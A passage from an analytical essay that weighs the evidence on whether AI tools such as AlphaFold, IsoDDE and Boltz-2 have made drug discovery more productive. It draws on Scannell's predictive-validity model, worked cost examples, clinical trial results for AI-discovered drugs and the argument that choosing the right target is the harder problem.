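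More broadly, Scannell sees AI in drug research as a "sociotechnical" problem, a term he takes from the innovation scholar Fred Steward. The Apollo moon landings were a "technoscientific" problem, which engineers could solve with enough money. In a sociotechnical problem, technology, regulation, business and working habits must change together, as they did when refrigeration spread through the food supply. Scannell therefore finds it hard to predict how quickly AI will affect productivity, and he calls the wilder optimistic forecasts "preposterous".

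His main analogy is the electrified factory. American factories once used a large steam engine to drive machines through belts and shafts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the belts and shafts, and productivity barely rose. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt their factories to deliver power to each workstation. Scannell suspects that many AI drug companies have so far only replaced the engine. He credits the analogy to David Shaywitz, a physician who has worked in the drug industry and writes about it. In *Useful Fictions or Distorting Frames?*, Shaywitz (2026) traces it to the Stanford scholar Paul David.

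The analogy gives more reason for hope than the rest of Scannell's argument, because electricity did eventually transform factories. It also slightly weakens the crystallography precedent, since cheap structures may have done less than they could have because companies never reorganised their research around them. But while a factory owner could see straight away whether a new layout produced more goods, a drug company that reorganises its research may wait ten years to find out whether it picks better drugs. Until then, it has to rely on the same imperfect tests.

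### Ligands, drugs and phase 2 trials

Scannell also co-wrote *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 Perspective in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery led by Andreas Bender, whose earlier papers Scannell had recommended to Soschner. Shaywitz, another co-author, describes its argument in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). According to the Perspective, there is disappointingly limited evidence that AI has had a clinically relevant effect. This agrees with what Scannell predicted in 2023, but he helped write the Perspective, so it is hardly an independent check.

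Much of its argument depends on the difference between a ligand, which is any molecule that binds to a target, and a drug. A drug also has to reach the right tissue in sufficient quantity, have little effect on other proteins, be acceptably safe, and work in people. Public databases list more than a million ligands with known biological activity, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. AI could add millions more ligands without producing many more drugs.

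The Perspective also models where an improvement in speed, cost or success rate would help most. The largest benefit comes from raising clinical success rates, especially around phase 2. Yet much of the work on AI concerns finding hits and ligands, where data are plentiful.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why phase 2 matters. Suppose each candidate costs $30 million to discover and prepare for trials, then $25 million in phase 1, $50 million in phase 2 and $200 million in phase 3. If 60% pass phase 1, 30% pass phase 2 and 60% pass phase 3, about 11% succeed and each success costs about $1.12 billion. Halving the cost of everything before the trials would reduce that by 12%. Raising the phase 2 success rate from 30% to 45% would reduce it by 23%, even though the company would then pay for more phase 3 trials. The candidates would have to be better, because making phase 2 easier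 to pass would only move the failures to phase 3.

Better structures could raise phase 2 success somewhat. Some drugs fail because too little of the compound reaches the target or binds to it, and chemists with a good structure might fix part of that. In an essay that Shaywitz discusses alongside the Perspective, Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, accepts that such failures happen but thinks choosing the biological mechanism is usually the harder problem. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Companies were evidently able to make compounds against those targets, but they seemed to lack confidence in new targets.

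The Perspective also distinguishes between checking a model and checking the process that uses it. Two models may have the same overall accuracy, yet one may be better at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other at rejecting compounds with serious faults. Which is more useful depends on the decision a project team has to make. A model can also perform well for the wrong reason. The Perspective's supplement describes a study that compared bitter and non-bitter compounds to find the chemical fragments most typical of bitterness. The top-ranked fragments were pieces of sugar rings, probably because many of the bitter compounds were natural products, which often carry sugars.

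Bender and his co-authors recommend starting with the decisions that matter most to patients and working back to the measurements that could inform them. Researchers would first show that a laboratory measurement predicts clinical results, and only then collect it on a large scale and train AI on it.

In the same article, Shaywitz gives his own view of AlphaFold, which he calls "a magnificent achievement" in a field unusually well suited to AI. Researchers had decades of experimental structures to learn from, and they could pool data from very distantly related species because folding works in much the same way across them. He warns against treating AlphaFold as proof of what AI will do next, because the data are much poorer for most of the questions that decide whether a drug helps patients. His reasoning is close to what Scannell told Soschner about data and algorithms, but Scannell did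 not apply it to AlphaFold by name.

### An illustration: better predictions of binding

Scannell's correlation model can show how much a better prediction of binding might help. This application is not his, and the correlations are invented. Suppose that how tightly compounds bind to a certain target has a correlation of 0.3 with their clinical value. A computer program scores compounds from the target's structure, and the score is related to clinical value only through binding. Then:

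correlation of score with clinical value = correlation of score with binding × correlation of binding with clinical value

If better structures raise the score's correlation with binding from 0.5 to 0.9, its predictive validity rises from 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The table shows the effect when 1% of compounds are good and the company advances the top 1 in 10,000.

| How the company ranks compounds | Predictive validity | Share of advanced compounds that are good |
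|---|---|---|
| Computed score, correlation of 0.5 with binding | 0.15 | 4% |
| Computed score, correlation of 0.9 with binding | 0.27 | 10% |
| Binding measured in the laboratory | 0.30 | 12% |

The improvement is worth having because it more than doubles the share of good compounds. But even a perfect prediction of binding could not do better than 0.3, which the company could already get by measuring binding in the lab.

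The program is cheap, though. Scannell and Bosley place structure-based screening by computer at the inexpensive end of the range of tests and human trials at the other. If the company used the better score to pick the top 1 in a million compounds, about 15% of those it advanced would be good, more than if it measured binding in 10,000 compounds for each one it advanced. That is still less than half the 35% that a test with a predictive validity of 0.5 gave in the earlier worked example, with 10,000 compounds tested for each one advanced.

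The ceiling of 0.3 holds only if the score contains no other information about clinical value. Researchers could use predicted structures to check whether a compound is likely to bind to other proteins and cause side effects, and a score that took this into account could exceed that ceiling.

A better target would also raise the ceiling. If binding had a correlation of 0.6 with clinical value, the same improvement in the program would raise its predictive validity from 0.30 to 0.54, and the share of good compounds from 12% to 41%. Structure prediction is therefore most useful for targets that already have good evidence behind them, such as strong support from human genetics.

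## Evidence on whether AlphaFold relieves the constraint

The best argument that AlphaFold will make drugs cheaper to discover is that it could improve the starting pool of candidates, which the 2016 model takes as given. Suppose a protein clearly drives a disease, but chemists have no structure to design compounds against. A predicted structure might let them start, and candidates aimed at that protein would be better than average even before testing.

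The formula behind the earlier worked example gives an idea of the possible gain. With a predictive validity of 0.5 and 10,000 candidates tested for each one that passes, doubling the share of good candidates from 1% to 2% raises the positive predictive value from 35% to about 47%. Increasing throughput tenfold would raise it by about the same amount.

### New targets

A protein is "druggable" if it has a pocket or some other feature that a drug could plausibly bind to. Al-Lazikani (2026) reports in *Data science*, an article for Cancer Research UK, that AlphaFold 2's public predictions have doubled the number of druggable proteins available to researchers. The figure comes from Al-Lazikani's own lab at the MD Anderson Cancer Center.

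Doubling the number of druggable proteins does not double the share of good candidates. If the new proteins matter in disease no more often than the old ones, companies only gain more targets to choose from, and the 2012 paper had already concluded that targets were not in short supply. The benefit depends on how many of the new proteins also have strong evidence linking them to a disease, and Al-Lazikani does not give that number.

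The cancer protein KRAS shows how valuable such a target can be. For decades, researchers regarded it as a central driver of cancer but could not find anywhere for a drug to bind. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) reports that the pocket that eventually worked is invisible in the protein's usual structure, and that a compound that bonds permanently to KRAS revealed it. Approved drugs followed. To make KRAS druggable, chemists therefore needed to know how the protein changes shape, not just a structure of it. Stańczak and Niazi credit experiments and classical computational methods with the decisive work on KRAS and the three other cancer proteins they examine.

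One of those other proteins is c-Myc, whose structure AlphaFold 3's server can't predict. Al-Lazikani blames a lack of experimental data, since AlphaFold mainly recognises structures similar to known ones. But more data may not solve the problem, because the functional part of c-Myc is largely disordered. It keeps changing shape and has no fixed pocket to predict.

The number of new targets entering development fell from around 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024, even though the total number of drug programmes nearly doubled between 2015 and 2024. These figures, from L.E.K. Consulting, appear in Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to an essay by Daphne Koller. If a lack of structures had been keeping companies away from new targets, the number should have risen after AlphaFold's predictions came out in 2021. The fall suggests that something else was keeping them away,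 though three years is a short time to build a programme around a new structure, and companies may have had financial reasons to avoid risk.

### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs, which helped develop AlphaFold 3, agreed that understanding structures "alone was not sufficient" for designing real drugs on a computer. It wrote this in February 2026, when it introduced its drug design engine, IsoDDE. It also acknowledged that AlphaFold 3 can perform poorly on proteins and compounds unlike those it was trained on.

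IsoDDE is much better at this. On the hardest part of the Runs N' Poses benchmark, where the protein-compound pairs are very different from the training examples, it more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy. It predicts how tightly a compound binds more accurately than the best physics-based simulations, at a fraction of the cost. It can also find new pockets from a protein's amino acid sequence alone, and in one test it correctly modelled a pocket that stays hidden until a compound binds. KRAS was so difficult to target because its pocket was hidden, so the ability to find hidden pockets is the advance most likely to open up targets that researchers already have good reason to pursue.

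None of this has yet reached patients. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding in November 2026, reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immune disease, and said it was moving its first programmes "towards clinical trials". It also plans to work with partners to understand the mechanisms of disease, a problem that better molecular design does not solve.

### Tests of predicted structures and binding

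Early reactions to AlphaFold were cautious about how much it would help drug discovery. Mullard (2022), in *What does AlphaFold mean for drug discovery?*, called the advance in structure prediction revolutionary but its implications for drug discovery "more incremental", at least for now. One doubt was whether predicted structures were accurate enough for screening, since earlier studies had found them worse than experimental ones.

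In a 2024 study in Science, Jiankun Lyu and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold 2's predicted protein structures could guide the search for compounds that bind as well as experimental structures do. They used software to match billions of compounds against the structures, and the predictions worked just as well for the two targets they examined. In Rockefeller University's *AI could accelerate drug discovery. But only if we can trust it*, Lyu estimates that a predicted structure could significantly speed up about a third of projects, saving up to a few years compared with obtaining a new structure by experiment. The study shows that a prediction can sometimes replace the experiment, but two targets are too few to establish how often.

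Later programs also predict binding strength. One of them, Boltz-2, was trained on protein structures and millions of binding measurements, and its developers claim that it approaches the accuracy of the best physics-based simulations while running far faster. In *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 16,780 compounds aimed at a protein from the Covid-19 virus and 21,702 aimed at tankyrase 2, a cancer target, and compared its predictions with their own physics-based simulations. The correlation was 0.24 for the viral protein and 0.45 for tankyrase 2. Among the 100 compounds that Boltz-2 ranked highest for each target, there was no correlation.

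Wan and colleagues conclude that Boltz-2 cannot reliably identify lead compounds, but their comparison with laboratory measurements is evidence against this. For 1,137 compounds tested against tankyrase 2, Boltz-2's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the measured values, compared with 0.23 for the simulations. Boltz-2's disagreement with the simulations is therefore weak evidence against it.

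They reply that Boltz-2 had probably been trained on very similar compounds. It did about as well on measurements added after its training data ended, but those newer compounds closely resembled older ones. They also point out that the laboratory data are noisy. In the worst cases, two labs' results for the same compound differed by a factor of thousands. Boltz-2 therefore probably works well on compounds like those in its training data, but its accuracy on unfamiliar ones remains unclear. Stańczak and Niazi cite another assessment in which programs of this kind did much better on structures similar to their training data. This matters for newly druggable proteins, which have few known compounds to train the programs on.

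Both studies also measure only binding, not benefit to patients.

### AI-discovered drugs in human trials

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) was the first analysis of how these drugs fare in trials. It covered 75 compounds from companies built around AI, all of which had entered trials since 2015. The Phase 1 success rate was 80–90%, well above the industry's historical average, but the Phase 2 rate was about 40%, which is typical for the industry. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the underlying counts as 21 successes out of 24 in Phase 1 and 4 out of 10 in Phase 2.

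This fits Scannell's account. A tool that improved molecules but not the choice of target would raise the Phase 1 success rate, which depends mainly on safety, and leave the Phase 2 success rate roughly unchanged.

But ten trials are too few to establish that. With 4 successes out of 10, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 12% to 74%. The result is consistent with AI having nearly doubled the Phase 2 success rate or sharply reduced it.

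Jayatunga and colleagues' sample also included vaccines and existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and an existing drug may already have a safety record in people. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports another objection, from Bender and colleagues, that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. That could explain the high Phase 1 success rate without any improvement from AI. But established biology should also make Phase 2 easier, so an ordinary Phase 2 success rate would then be slightly disappointing.

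The analysis provides little evidence about AlphaFold, because it covers trials up to 2023 and AlphaFold's predictions became widely available only in July 2021. Chemists must have designed nearly all the compounds with Phase 2 results before then.

If the Phase 1 advantage is real, it would lower the cost of each successful drug even without any gain in Phase 2. In the last section's invented example, each successful drug cost about $1.12 billion. Raising the Phase 1 success rate from 60% to 87.5%, with everything else unchanged, would cut that to about $960 million, a saving of 14%. Raising the Phase 2 rate from 30% to 45% would save more (23%).

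More recent reports have not settled the matter. Jayanth's *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a summary of the analysis for Boston Consulting Group, sees reason to expect improvement in Phases 2 and 3, since many companies are now investing in finding better targets. Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026) warns that the Phase 1 advantage might not last into later trials. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed. Exscientia dropped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of the same type had little effect, a problem that a better molecule would not have solved.

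The FDA had not approved an AI-discovered drug by November 18, 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Nimbus Therapeutics and Takeda, and the agency should decide on it in early 2027. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin, against 11% to 13% on placebo. Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against an already known target. Its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug" for a compound the company identified in 2020. Zasocitinib shows what computational chemistry can do with a sound target, but it predates the release of AlphaFold's predictions.

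### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a better test of AI because AI chose the target too. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company's software ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, networks of interacting genes, and the text of papers, trials and grant applications. After filters for properties such as novelty and suitability for a small molecule, the top result was TNIK, a protein nobody had studied as a target for this disease.

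A second program then designed compounds to fit a pocket in TNIK. The early ones bound tightly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so chemists had to fix those faults before they had a usable drug. It took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a candidate for preclinical development.

Ren and colleagues did not need AlphaFold for this because they worked from crystal structures of TNIK. *Structural Insight into TNIK Inhibition* describes experimental structures of the protein bound to inhibitors. AlphaFold could still help similar projects. One of the filters in their method was whether a protein had an available crystal structure, so reliable predictions could let the software evaluate more proteins.

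According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 adults in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. In the most encouraging result, reported in *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, lung capacity rose by 98.4 mL in patients on the 60 mg dose and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual patients could account for much of that difference.

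Insilico dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib in September 2026. The trial will compare the drug with placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, with the main results due around October 2029. Success would be good evidence that AI can find a useful new target, the harder part of the problem on Scannell's account, but little evidence about structure prediction. It would also be one case among several, and a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found with AI has already failed.

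### Whether the target is the main problem

Koller's 2026 essay, "Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands", argues that AI has concentrated on the wrong part of drug discovery. insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* sums up her complaint as "better keys" for the "wrong locks". Shaywitz explains that Koller divides the work into three steps: getting from a disease to a mechanism, from the mechanism to a drug, and from the drug to the right patients. AI has made most of its visible progress in the second step, which includes AlphaFold.

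Her companion document has good evidence that lack of benefit is the main reason drugs fail. Of 640 new drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008, 54% failed. Of those failures, 57% were due to lack of benefit and 17% to safety problems. Companies have also improved drug molecules before without getting the biology right. In 1991, about 40% of failures happened because the body absorbed or processed a drug badly. Companies introduced early tests for this, and by 2000 the figure was about 10%. Failures from lack of benefit did not become less common over the same period, and new drugs kept getting more expensive.

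After AstraZeneca began to scrutinise targets, drug exposure and patient selection more strictly when choosing projects, the share of its candidates that completed Phase 3 successfully rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, before AlphaFold. The company said that its main remaining cause of failure was a mistaken hypothesis about the disease. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, so other changes may also have contributed to the improvement.

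Deep Phenotype does not estimate how many efficacy failures come from a wrong target rather than from too little of the drug reaching the tissue or a badly designed trial. Koller also has a commercial interest in the argument, since insitro uses AI to find targets.

Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, made a similar case soon after the release of AlphaFold's human protein predictions. In Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain*, he argues that it is "very, very rare" for a missing structure to hold up a drug project. Chemists usually find out whether their compounds are improving by testing them on the pure protein or on living cells. A structure may or may not suggest what to make next. Drugs fail in trials because researchers chose the wrong target or because the drug does something nobody expected, and having a structure doesn't prevent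 either problem.

One of Lowe's objections, that AlphaFold could not predict how a protein shifts when a small molecule binds to it, is out of date because AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE now often can. His main argument still applies to most projects that companies start. But companies tend to start projects they think are feasible, so chemists have little experience with targets that companies passed over for lack of a structure. Lyu's estimate that predictions could speed up a third of projects also suggests that structures matter more often than Lowe allows, though a faster project can still have the wrong target.

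### When results could be expected

AlphaFold's defenders can fairly reply that it is too early to expect approved drugs. Deep Phenotype puts the time from choosing a candidate to launching it at 108 months. A company that started work when AlphaFold's predictions came out in July 2021 and found a candidate in 18 months, as Insilico did, would launch its drug around January 2032. Koller's companion document estimates that AI could remove 11–17% of the 108 months, mostly by making trials run more smoothly, which would move the launch to mid-2030 at the earliest. Trials would still have to last long enough to show whether the drug works.

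The lack of an approved AlphaFold drug in 2026 therefore doesn't show whether AlphaFold helps, because none would be expected yet either way. Koller's and Lowe's arguments are about why drugs fail, so they don't depend on this lack. Phase 2 results will be a better test. On the same timetable, the first drugs whose targets were chosen because of AlphaFold's 2021 predictions should finish Phase 2 around the start of 2028. If AlphaFold has made unusually good targets available, those drugs should succeed in Phase 2 more often than the industry average.
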